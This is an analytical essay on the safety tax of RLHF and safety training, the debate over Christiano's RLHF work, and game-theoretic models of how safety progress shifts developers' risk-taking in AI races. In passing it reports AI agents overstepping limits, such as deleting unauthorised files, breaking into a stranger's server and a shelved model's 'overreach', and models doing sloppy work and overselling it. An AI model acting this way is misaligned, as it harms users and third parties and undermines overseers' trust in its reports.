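In the last step, the language model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The preference model does the scoring because the workers could not rate that many replies. About once a week, the team gave the workers a newly trained model to talk to and added the resulting comparisons to the data.

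The procedure itself has nothing to do with safety. Whether the model ends up safer depends on what people reward.

### Gains for large models, losses for small ones

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared each model's average accuracy before and after RLHF on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The two largest, with about 13 and 52 billion, improved on every test except one of trivia when they had to answer without worked examples, and scored about the same as before when they got a few. The researchers gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms a large model's abilities.

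A model without RLHF does about as well as one with it once a few worked examples show it what kind of answer the tester wants. So RLHF probably made existing knowledge easier to access and added little new knowledge. The coding results fit this explanation. RLHF on ordinary conversation made the larger coding models better at writing programs, but giving the original models a well-designed prompt worked slightly better. RLHF is still a large improvement for a product, since few customers will write worked examples before asking a question.

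Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred a model trained only to be helpful, but that model was much easier to provoke into harmful behavior. Preference models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The conflict was weaker in larger preference models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and 1.5 percent in the largest.

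*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, reports that RLHF made models much better at following instructions, and that adding harmlessness data made them significantly less harmful than training for helpfulness alone. The combined training gave developers a better product than a model with neither kind of training, but the harmlessness data made the model less helpful than one trained only for helpfulness. GPT-5's training on safe answers may have had a similar effect.

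Some of that loss came from how Bai and colleagues collected their data. Because the workers picked the more harmful reply, the model learned what to avoid but had no examples of good answers to dangerous requests. It could also score well by flatly refusing. The researchers wanted a model more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain its objection and try to talk the user out of the plan.

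### What researchers have found since

Later results were less encouraging. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as RLHF continued and the reward rose, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Stopping early reduced the losses but also the reward. Moderate RLHF can therefore improve performance on some tasks, but further training can make it worse.

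In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version the refusals came with a short stock line of reasoning, and in the other with long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

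| | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, and the model lost more than it had gained from learning to reason, even though it had well over 10 billion parameters. But this training was much cruder than RLHF. It took about ten minutes on eight chips and didn't reward the model for staying useful.

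The training data may matter more than the model's size. Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons mostly with 52-billion-parameter models and wondered whether this made the data better suited to large models. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with the long-reasoning refusals, which came from a DeepSeek model. A smaller DeepSeek model trained on them lost just 1 point of accuracy on the science test, though its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model lost 8 points of accuracy, and its harmful answers rose slightly.

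Researchers have since tried to remove the cost. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* uses geometry. Every training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety *g*ₛ and the one that improves reasoning *g*ᵣ. If the two point partly against each other, their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative and a step towards safety costs some reasoning. The method removes the conflicting part:

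$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

Suppose moving right improves reasoning, and the safety step goes one unit left and two units up. The correction removes the leftward part, so the step goes only two units up and leaves reasoning unchanged. In reported tests on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the method improved safety and reduced needless refusals without a loss of general reasoning. The correction protects reasoning only approximately, because it ignores smaller effects that grow with the size of the step. It also shortens the safety step whenever the two goals conflict, so some of the trade-off may remain as slower progress on safety.

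All this work tries to eliminate the safety tax, so it counts as cheaper safety. *SAVeR²* defines the tax so that it can't be negative, which means a technique that improved reasoning would score the same as one that left it unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the text a model first learns from and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities, also belongs in this category. A technique with no safety tax removes a reason for developers to skip safety, whereas RLHF gave them a reason to want it.

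### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would move on to harder problems, such as how to handle actions whose consequences nobody can judge. More ambitious methods, including debate, also need a model that can learn from a costly overseer.

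The main criticism of RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. His "wild guess" is that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, which might bring powerful AI forward by a few days.

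He also thinks that holding back RLHF would have been a poor way to slow AI down, because people would have underestimated the models for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He compares it to lobbying against a simpler tax code in the hope that people will come to hate taxes more.

Two months after ChatGPT came out, a critic commenting on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed that success to the free chat interface, the focus on conversation and the public's ignorance of how good the models had already become.

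The two were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that and estimated the resulting speed-up at one or two weeks. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic replied that much of the new money would go directly into building general AI and might speed it up three to five times as much per dollar as the average investment. That would turn one or two weeks into three to ten. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than these estimates suggest.

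The remaining question is whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, while one commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model. But the two models may also have had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an "economically unviable" product built without RLHF. This would be good evidence if we knew how Microsoft trained Sydney, but the critic relied on an outsider's guess.

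Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve little credit for its benefits, and if not, those researchers are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen sooner, and that the benefits and harms of doing so still have to be weighed. I think this is right, but his defence then depends on whether better preparation for the harder problems outweighs a few weeks of lost time, and nobody can measure that.

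Another objection is that RLHF hides problems. It trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that looks fine but isn't, which might give developers a false sense of security. Christiano points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer, when they want to study the hidden faults. He thinks an improvement to RLHF helps safety only if it addresses a real failure.

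The critics' worry applies to more than RLHF, because other safety research can also advance capability. Getting a model to do what its user wants makes it more useful. Teaching a model what people value may require it to understand people better, and that understanding has other uses. Research on failures can contribute too. A commenter in the same discussion argued that a realistic imitation of a dangerous future system has to share some of what makes that system capable, so building one means working on capability. Profits also advance capability by paying for larger models.

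### When each unit of capability earns more

The capability-choice model shows how a better product can lead a developer to take more risk. The lab chooses a capability *C*, survival is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), and *k* is how much better the lab thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose a technique makes customers pay a share *b* more for each unit of capability. (In the spending model, *b* was the revenue that each unit of safety work brought back.) On average the lab now gets

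$$e^{-C/S}\,\big((1+b)\,C + k\big)$$

One more unit of capability adds 1 + *b* to the payoff and puts a share 1/*S* of the whole payoff at risk. The two balance when

$$1+b = \frac{(1+b)\,C+k}{S} \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = S - \frac{k}{1+b}$$

With *k* = 1 and *S* = 5, a lab without the technique chooses a capability of 4, and the probability of survival is 0.45. If the technique doubles what capability earns (*b* = 1) and does nothing else, the lab chooses 4.5 and the probability falls to 0.41. Doubling the earnings changes the lab's choice as much as halving *k* would, because life without AI is now worth less relative to what capability earns.

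The size of the drop depends on how cautious the lab is. With *k* = 3, survival falls from 0.67 to 0.50, but with *k* = 0 it stays at 0.37 whatever customers pay. The technique can also lead a lab to deploy a product it would otherwise have withheld. At *S* = 0.8 and *k* = 1, for example, the lab deploys a capability of 0.3 instead of nothing, and survival drops from 1 to 0.69.

How much safety must the technique add to make up for this? For the lab that went from 0.45 to 0.41, the answer depends on the kind of safety:

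| What the technique also does | Improvement needed to get survival back to its old level |
|---|---|
| Raises the safety ceiling | About 10.5 percent, for example from 0.80 to 0.884 |
| Raises *S*, and the lab doesn't notice | 12.5 percent, from 5 to about 5.6 |
| Raises *S*, and the lab knows | No amount is enough while the lab is below its capability limit; with a limit of 9, *S* must rise from 5 to 11.25 |

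A ceiling that starts above about 0.905 can't rise by 10.5 percent, so even a perfect technique couldn't make up the difference. The last row is the discouraging one for RLHF, because its improvements are easy to see. A lab that sees its model become more polite and obedient will take that into account when it decides what to build next.

### More ability or more reliability

A product can improve because the system can do more, or because customers trust it more with tasks it could already do. In the model, the doubling of *b* represents greater trust, whereas greater ability raises the capability limit. The table compares a lab that is holding back with one that has reached a capability limit of 9, both with *k* = 1.

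| | Survival, lab holding back (*S* = 5) | Survival, lab at its limit (*S* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Customers pay twice as much per unit of capability | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| The capability limit rises by 25 percent | 0.45 | 0.57 |

A higher limit doesn't help a lab that is holding back, and a lab already at its limit can't respond to higher prices by building more. To cancel the effect of the higher limit, *S* would have to rise by 25 percent too, from 20 to 25.

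When ChatGPT came out, developers were holding back very little, so higher prices alone would have changed their choices less than the investment that followed. That investment paid for larger models and so raised the limit on what developers could build. The estimates of a few weeks' acceleration refer to the effect of this investment. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some of their training, so the temptation from higher prices had become more relevant.

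Reliability is worth most in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Suppose an agent does jobs worth $10 each but sometimes does something the customer never authorised, such as deleting the wrong files, at an average cost of $500. If this happens in 2 percent of jobs, the agent is worth nothing. At 1 percent it is worth $5 a job, and at 0.1 percent it is worth $9.50. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.1 percent nearly doubles what a customer would pay, although the agent can't do anything new. This increase corresponds to a *b* of 0.9 in the model.

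The evidence that buyers reward safer behaviour is mostly indirect. If the critic was right about Sydney, it was an early example of bad behaviour spoiling a product. The same critic thought controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. GPT-5's safety training made its answers more helpful as well as safer. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it evidently didn't think the model's extra persistence made up for its overreach. But the company was also under outside pressure, so the decision doesn't show what customers would have paid for a more obedient agent.

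Some evidence points the other way. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were commercial products when Redwood Research's essay described them doing sloppy work and overselling it. Customers either put up with this or didn't notice.

Customers can only pay for reliability they can recognise. Bai and colleagues gave their preference models two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and confident, but wrongly said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The preference models strongly preferred the wrong answer. The researchers concluded that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough.

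Customers also have little reason to pay for reliability that protects somebody else. A customer will look for a better agent if theirs deletes their files, but if it breaks into a stranger's server to finish the job sooner, the stranger bears the loss and the customer may be pleased with the speed.

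## What each kind does between rivals who choose how much risk to take

A lab with no rival takes risks to gain capability. A lab with a rival also takes them because the rival might otherwise win, and this second motive changes what each kind of safety progress achieves.

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the *safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model*, which describes rival developers who choose how much risk to take. Modeling Cooperation turned it into a web app and introduced it with a puzzle. Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and tell every relevant company and government. How could the systems that companies deploy several years later be as risky as those they deployed before the breakthrough?

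### A breakthrough that leaves the risk unchanged

Each company in the SPT model chooses a point on the curve that relates safety to performance. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its old performance would have a safer system. But powerful systems that were too dangerous to build are now less dangerous, and a company that doesn't build them may lose to one that does. Every company therefore moves along the new curve towards more performance and less safety. When this movement cancels the whole safety gain, the result is *full offset*, meaning more capable systems with the same chance of disaster as before.

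Modeling Cooperation contrasts this with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where people usually offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risk. Motor racing is a closer comparison. According to *notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Driving slightly faster there often makes a driver much more likely to win, whereas an ordinary driver who speeds saves only a few minutes.

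Companies can fully offset a safety improvement only while they can still raise performance. In the SPT model, the capability limit is called the *performance boundary*. Once companies reach it, any safety improvement lowers the risk, as it does for the lone lab at its limit. One graph from the web app shows total safety staying flat as alignment gets cheaper, then rising once the companies reach the boundary. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. A safety improvement could also move the boundary by helping researchers develop more powerful technology. Companies would then offset some of the improvement, though probably less than companies far from the boundary would.

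A breakthrough can also raise the overall risk in the SPT model, but only if it makes systems safer at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers these conditions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

### A contest between two developers

A small contest, invented as an illustration, shows full offset in numbers. Two developers choose capabilities *C*₁ and *C*₂, and the first wins with probability *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂). Jensen and colleagues use the same rule. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and its survival probability is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is again the safety work that outsiders have done. A developer gets 1 if it wins and no disaster follows. It gets 0 if it loses or if there is a disaster. The first developer's average payoff is therefore

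$$\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}\;e^{-C_1/S}$$

One more unit of capability raises its chance of winning by a fraction 1/*C*₁ − 1/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) and lowers its survival by a fraction 1/*S*. It stops where the two are equal:

$$\frac{1}{C_1}-\frac{1}{C_1+C_2}=\frac{1}{S}$$

The developers are identical, so in equilibrium both choose the same *C*. The left side becomes 1/(2*C*), which gives

$$C=\frac{S}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P=e^{-1/2}\approx 0.61$$

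The survival probability no longer depends on *S*. If outsiders double *S* from 10 to 20, each developer raises its capability from 5 to 10, and survival stays at 0.61. The developers don't benefit either, since each still wins half the time and gets 0.30 on average. If both had stayed at 5, survival would have risen to 0.78 and each developer's average to 0.39, but either could then have gained at the other's expense by raising its capability.

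All the risk in this contest comes from rivalry. The prize doesn't depend on how capable the winning system is, so a developer with no rival would deploy the least capable system it could. If the prize instead grew in proportion to capability, each developer would choose a capability of 1.5*S* and the probability of survival would be 0.22, again regardless of *S*.

With *n* developers, each chooses *S*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The probability of survival is 0.51 with three developers and 0.41 with ten. It never falls below 0.37, which is also the probability for the lone lab that thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe.

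Assuming that losing is worth nothing is harsh, because it makes a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Suppose instead that a developer values that success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is its enmity towards the rival. With two developers, each then chooses *ηS*/2, and the probability of survival is *e*^(−*η*/2), or 0.86 when *η* is 0.3. Lower enmity makes the contest safer, but more safety work still has no effect on survival.

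### The three kinds in the contest

A cost reduction again means a higher *S*. The developers offset it completely by raising capability until they reach the capability limit. With a limit of 9, as before, they reach it when *S* is 18. After that, survival is *e*^(−9/*S*), which is 0.78 at *S* = 36 and 0.90 at *S* = 90. With three developers, each chooses more capability at a given *S*, so they reach the limit earlier, at *S* = 13.5. Once everyone is at the limit, the number of rivals no longer affects survival.

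Modeling Cooperation mentions that cheaper safety can also work through an insight that doesn't scale with performance. Suppose *S* is 10 and both developers have chosen a capability of 5. A new technique then doubles *S*, but only for systems with a capability of 5 or less. Neither developer wants to go beyond 5, because doing so would mean losing the technique's protection. Survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and the developers don't offset any of this gain by raising capability. A technique that fails on more powerful systems may therefore do more good in a race than one that works on all of them.

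An effectiveness gain raises the ceiling *M*. As with the lone lab, this doesn't change the best choice of capability, so neither developer offsets the gain. Raising the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.9 raises survival from 0.49 to 0.55. A higher ceiling could tempt a cautious lone lab into deploying, but here both developers always deploy, because a developer that stays out of the contest gets nothing. A developer with a comfortable business outside the race would still face the temptation.

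Performance-enhancing safety makes a product more competitive without making it more dangerous. If both developers' products become twice as competitive, the twos cancel in the formula for winning, and nothing changes. If only the first developer's product does, it wins with probability 2*C*₁/(2*C*₁ + *C*₂), and the two conditions for the best choice become

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1(2C_1+C_2)}=\frac1S \qquad\qquad \frac{2C_1}{C_2(2C_1+C_2)}=\frac1S$$

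Setting the left sides equal gives *C*₂² = 2*C*₁², so the rival chooses √2 times as much capability as the first developer, 0.59*S* compared with 0.41*S*. The first developer wins 59 percent of the time, with survival of 0.66, and the rival wins 41 percent of the time, with survival of 0.56. Overall survival is 0.62, barely above the original 0.61. A ninefold advantage would raise it to 0.70.

A private cost reduction works the same way. If *S* doubles for only the first developer, that developer takes the same risk as with the performance gain but chooses twice the capability. The chances of winning and of survival are the same as above. So a developer that keeps a safety technique to itself gets a competitive advantage, even if no customer notices the safety. When both developers have the technique, the advantage and the small safety gain disappear. The safety gain from a private technique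 matches another finding that Modeling Cooperation lists, that boosting only the leader's safety can reduce risk.

Modeling Cooperation also finds that helping the laggard can reduce risk when the leader is at its performance boundary. In the contest, this depends on how much help the laggard gets. Suppose the leader has *S* = 40 and is at the capability limit of 9, while the laggard has *S* = 5 and chooses a capability of 3.6. Survival is 0.71. Raising the laggard's *S* to 10 lowers survival slightly, to 0.70, because the laggard is still the more dangerous of the two and now wins more often. Raising it to 40 instead brings the laggard to the limit too, and survival rises to 0.80.

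### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In Jensen and colleagues' main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. In the two-developer contest, each developer still chooses *S*/2 under this assumption, because neither can change the other's risk. But survival now requires both systems to be safe, so its probability is 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.37. With three developers, it is 0.14.

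The ceiling *M* matters more in this version. If each system has an independent chance of a fault that no technique can catch, both must be free of such faults, and the probability of survival is proportional to *M*². Raising the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.9 then increases that probability by 27 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when only the winner matters.

A private performance gain, by contrast, does not improve safety. The advantaged developer takes less risk, 0.41*S* instead of 0.5*S*, but its rival takes more, 0.59*S* instead of 0.5*S*, so the total is still *S*. The total is the same for an advantage of any size, so survival remains 0.37.

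### Other rules for who wins

The contest so far rewards a proportional lead. A capability of 2 against 1 wins 67 percent of the time, while 10 against 9 wins only 53 percent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a rule that depends on the difference instead. Applied to the two-developer contest, the first developer's chance of winning is

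$$\frac{e^{mC_1}}{e^{mC_1}+e^{mC_2}}$$

Here *m* is *decisiveness*, which measures how much a given lead improves the odds of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at a very high *m* the leader wins almost every time. The rule depends only on the difference between the rivals, so 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 10 against 9. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this rule because the size of the gap seems to matter to people in such races. Scientists on the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet bioweapons programme cited the fear that a rival might catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety. That is a reasonable argument for considering gaps, but it doesn't show that differences matter more than ratios.

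Changing the rule removes full offset. When the developers are equally capable, one more unit of capability raises the chance of winning by a fraction *m*/2 and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/*S*. Neither fraction depends on *C*, so there is no intermediate balance point. Both developers stay at *C* = 0, the most capable system that carries no risk, if *S* is below 2/*m*, and both go to the limit if *S* is above 2/*m*. The table compares the two rules with *m* = 0.2 and a limit of 9.

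| Safety work *S* | Capability, ratio rule | Survival, ratio rule | Capability, difference rule | Survival, difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.61 | 9 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.61 | 9 | 0.61 |
| 36 | 9 | 0.78 | 9 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.90 |

Under the difference rule, raising *S* from 8 to 12 turns a perfectly safe race into one that ends in disaster more than half the time. Modeling Cooperation considers perverse results like this unlikely. This one meets both of the conditions for such a result, since *S* makes every system safer and the result depends on the rule for winning.

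The exponential survival curve causes the sudden jump but not the rise in risk. If survival is 1 − (*C*/*S*)², *m* = 1 and there is no capability limit, survival falls from 0.94 at *S* = 1 to 0.83 at *S* = 2. Under the ratio rule, the same curve gives a survival of 0.8 at every *S*. So full offset still holds if the survival curve changes shape, as long as survival depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*, but it does not hold if the rule for winning changes.

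Whether a shared performance gain is harmless also depends on the rule. Doubling both developers' performance doubles every difference between them, just as doubling *m* would. At *S* = 8, the threshold for racing falls from 10 to 5, both developers take the maximum risk, and survival drops from 1 to 0.32. Developers do not offset a higher ceiling under either rule, because *M* still multiplies the whole payoff. That would change if they had to pay for their capability, as they do in Jensen and colleagues' model, because a higher chance of collecting the prize would make them willing to spend more on winning it.

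Emery-Xu and colleagues find much the same pattern in their own model, where each of two states draws a capability at random and gives up performance to be safe. If neither state knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of

$$s=\frac{\mu}{2\,\eta\,D}$$

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, *μ* is the highest capability a state can draw. *D* is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with decisiveness. When the more capable state always wins, *D* is 1 and the formula is the earlier one for two teams, which settled at 0.5 with *μ* and *η* both equal to 1. If luck matters enough to bring *D* down to 0.5, both states play completely safe. *Information in risky technology races*, the three researchers' plain-language summary, explains that at low decisiveness cutting corners isn't worth the risk of an accident.

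The researchers expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, since everyone then knows how effort turns into success. Successive language models fit that description better than the first atomic bomb did, which suggests that decisiveness for AI is towards the dangerous end of the range. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and the summary warns against relying too much on any one model, including the researchers' own.

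Cheaper safety can also affect a race differently, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where full precaution lowers a team's score by one point. If research halves that penalty, dropping a precaution gains a team only half as many points, and the level of safety given by the model's formula doubles. Two teams that had settled at 0.5 go to full safety, and five teams go from 0.2 to 0.4. Developers don't offset cheaper safety at all here, because the technique reduces what they give up for safety, whereas *S* in the two-developer contest reduces what they give up for capability.

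The model by Jensen and colleagues falls between these two. In the earlier calculation, developers in this model offset about half of the gain from more productive safety compute. I find this middle case most plausible for a technique such as monitoring that needs less compute, since a developer can use the compute it saves for either goal.

### When one rival is ahead

The two-developer contest happens all at once, so neither developer can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, allows waiting. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and wins without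 risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, which is less than 1.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. The table below shows the behaviour they report. The last column is calculated from the values they chose, using a risk per deployment of 18 percent in the middle row and 16 percent in the bottom row.

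| Risk per deployment of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| About 17–20% | The laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful one | 9% |
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17% |

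A safety technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. Cutting it further to 5 percent, the lowest risk the example allows, would reduce the chance of disaster to about 5 percent, still slightly higher than when the risk was 21 percent. These figures are best cases because Stafford and colleagues always assume the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several.

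States that are more hostile to each other are willing to deploy their most powerful versions at higher risks. A safety technique then has less restraint to undo, so it is more likely to reduce the overall risk. As with companies at the performance boundary, safety research may help most in races between bitter enemies, although those races are never safer than races between milder rivals.

The gap between the rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. A laggard whose technology hardly works, or who doesn't much mind losing, waits, and the risk is lower than if the two were level. A laggard with strong enmity and a technology that has some chance of winning deploys it despite the risk. If it caught up, it could get the same capability from a version it understood better, so the risk would fall. The leader may also deploy earlier to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.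 In the draft's main result, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when the laggard's enmity, multiplied by the chance that deploying its less advanced technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, is above a certain threshold.

The effect of a performance-enhancing technique on risk depends on which developer receives it. In the two-developer contest, giving one to the leader slightly reduced the risk or left it unchanged. In the draft, giving one to the laggard could make an old technology good enough to gamble on, so a laggard that would have waited acts recklessly instead. If the technique brought the laggard fully level with the leader and enmity was high, the risk could fall.

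Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to make powerful weapons much safer, or work on making less powerful versions safer so that states choose those instead. The second suggestion fits the contest above, where the technique that worked only up to a capability of 5 kept its whole benefit. The first is harder to follow. Researchers would have to know how close the rivals are to deploying, and a laggard already deploying its most powerful version would go without the protection while they waited.

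## What safety progress does to the pace of rival developers

The two-developer contest leaves out the option of waiting. A real developer can delay its next system until safety research catches up, while still earning money from its current one. Stafford and colleagues allowed states to wait, but in their model a state that deployed could win the race outright. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line, and faster safety progress makes firms more willing to slow down.

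### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions raise a *safety threshold*, the highest capability that carries no risk of disaster, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it rises to their level.

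If the firms' capabilities are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the first firm earns

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$$

per unit of time. Here *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. *α* is the larger of the two, so both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start on the threshold, and that above it the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* per unit of time. They can *pace*, which means moving along the threshold at speed *g* with no risk, or they can race. Dividing by a firm's starting profit, the two options are worth

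$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

Pacing is worth more than racing when *λ*, the danger that racing adds, is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth that racing brings.

A firm whose rival races regardless faces a different comparison. Slowing down doesn't spare it the damage from the rival's progress, so each extra unit of its own capability is worth the full *α*. A firm that is ahead then gains from slowing down only if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*. These two cutoffs give three regions:

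- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. If the firms also discount the future steeply enough, no threat of retaliation can stop the race.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does best to race if it expects its rival to race whatever happens, even though both would be better off pacing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

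If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount. The cutoffs stay the same.

The table takes *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *r* = 3 from one of their examples. The constant risk of 0.3 is invented, and it means a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time spent racing.

| Speed of safety progress *g* | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
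|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.43 | Pacing only |

In this example, faster safety progress doesn't help a racing firm, but it lets a pacing firm grow faster without risk. The paper proves that faster safety progress favours pacing for any risk that rises with distance at a steady or slowing rate. Greater patience and a higher risk also favour pacing.

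In the middle row, one firm can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In the paper's example, where risk rises with distance, the leader tries pacing until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

### Why waiting pays

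Pacing firms also fully offset safety progress, since their capability grows exactly as fast as the threshold. But their survival probability starts at 1, whereas it was 0.61 for the rivals in the two-developer contest. Pacing firms therefore use faster safety progress to develop faster without risk.

Racing firms can't offset a safety gain by speeding up, because they are already at top speed, like companies at the performance boundary. Suppose two racing firms are on the threshold, *g* is 0.5, and a breakthrough suddenly raises the threshold by 0.1. The firms then face no risk for 0.2 units of time, until they pass the threshold again.

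The firms stop at the threshold because they lose little by waiting. They keep their current profits and can resume whenever they like, and safety catches up in the meantime. In the one-shot contest, a developer that held back gained nothing later. The result for pacing firms therefore depends on no firm being able to win the whole market permanently with a short lead. If one could, waiting would be much less attractive.

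Whether firms pause also depends on how far behind safety is. With *g* = 0.8 in the example above, tied firms in the pacing equilibrium pause only if they are less than about 0.034 above the threshold. If the gap is larger, waiting takes too long and they race forever. With *g* = 0.9, they would wait for a gap of up to 0.075. A single breakthrough can therefore sometimes stop a race. If the firms are 0.05 above the threshold at *g* = 0.8 and a discovery raises the threshold by 0.02, the gap falls to 0.03, so they pause, wait for safety to catch up, and then develop without risk.

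Faster safety progress doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when *g* is almost 1. With a constant risk of 0.3, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* passes 0.85. But if the risk is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racers who are only slightly ahead of safety face very little danger at first. As *g* approaches 1, the benefit and danger of racing shrink together, and neither comes to outweigh the other.

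The paper proves this result for proportional risk. A calculation from its formulas, with *α*, *β* and *r* as before, shows that racing is an equilibrium for any risk per unit of distance, *κ*, up to about 7.5 when *g* is 0.5, and up to about 4.8 when *g* is 0.9. The limit never falls below 4, however close *g* gets to 1.

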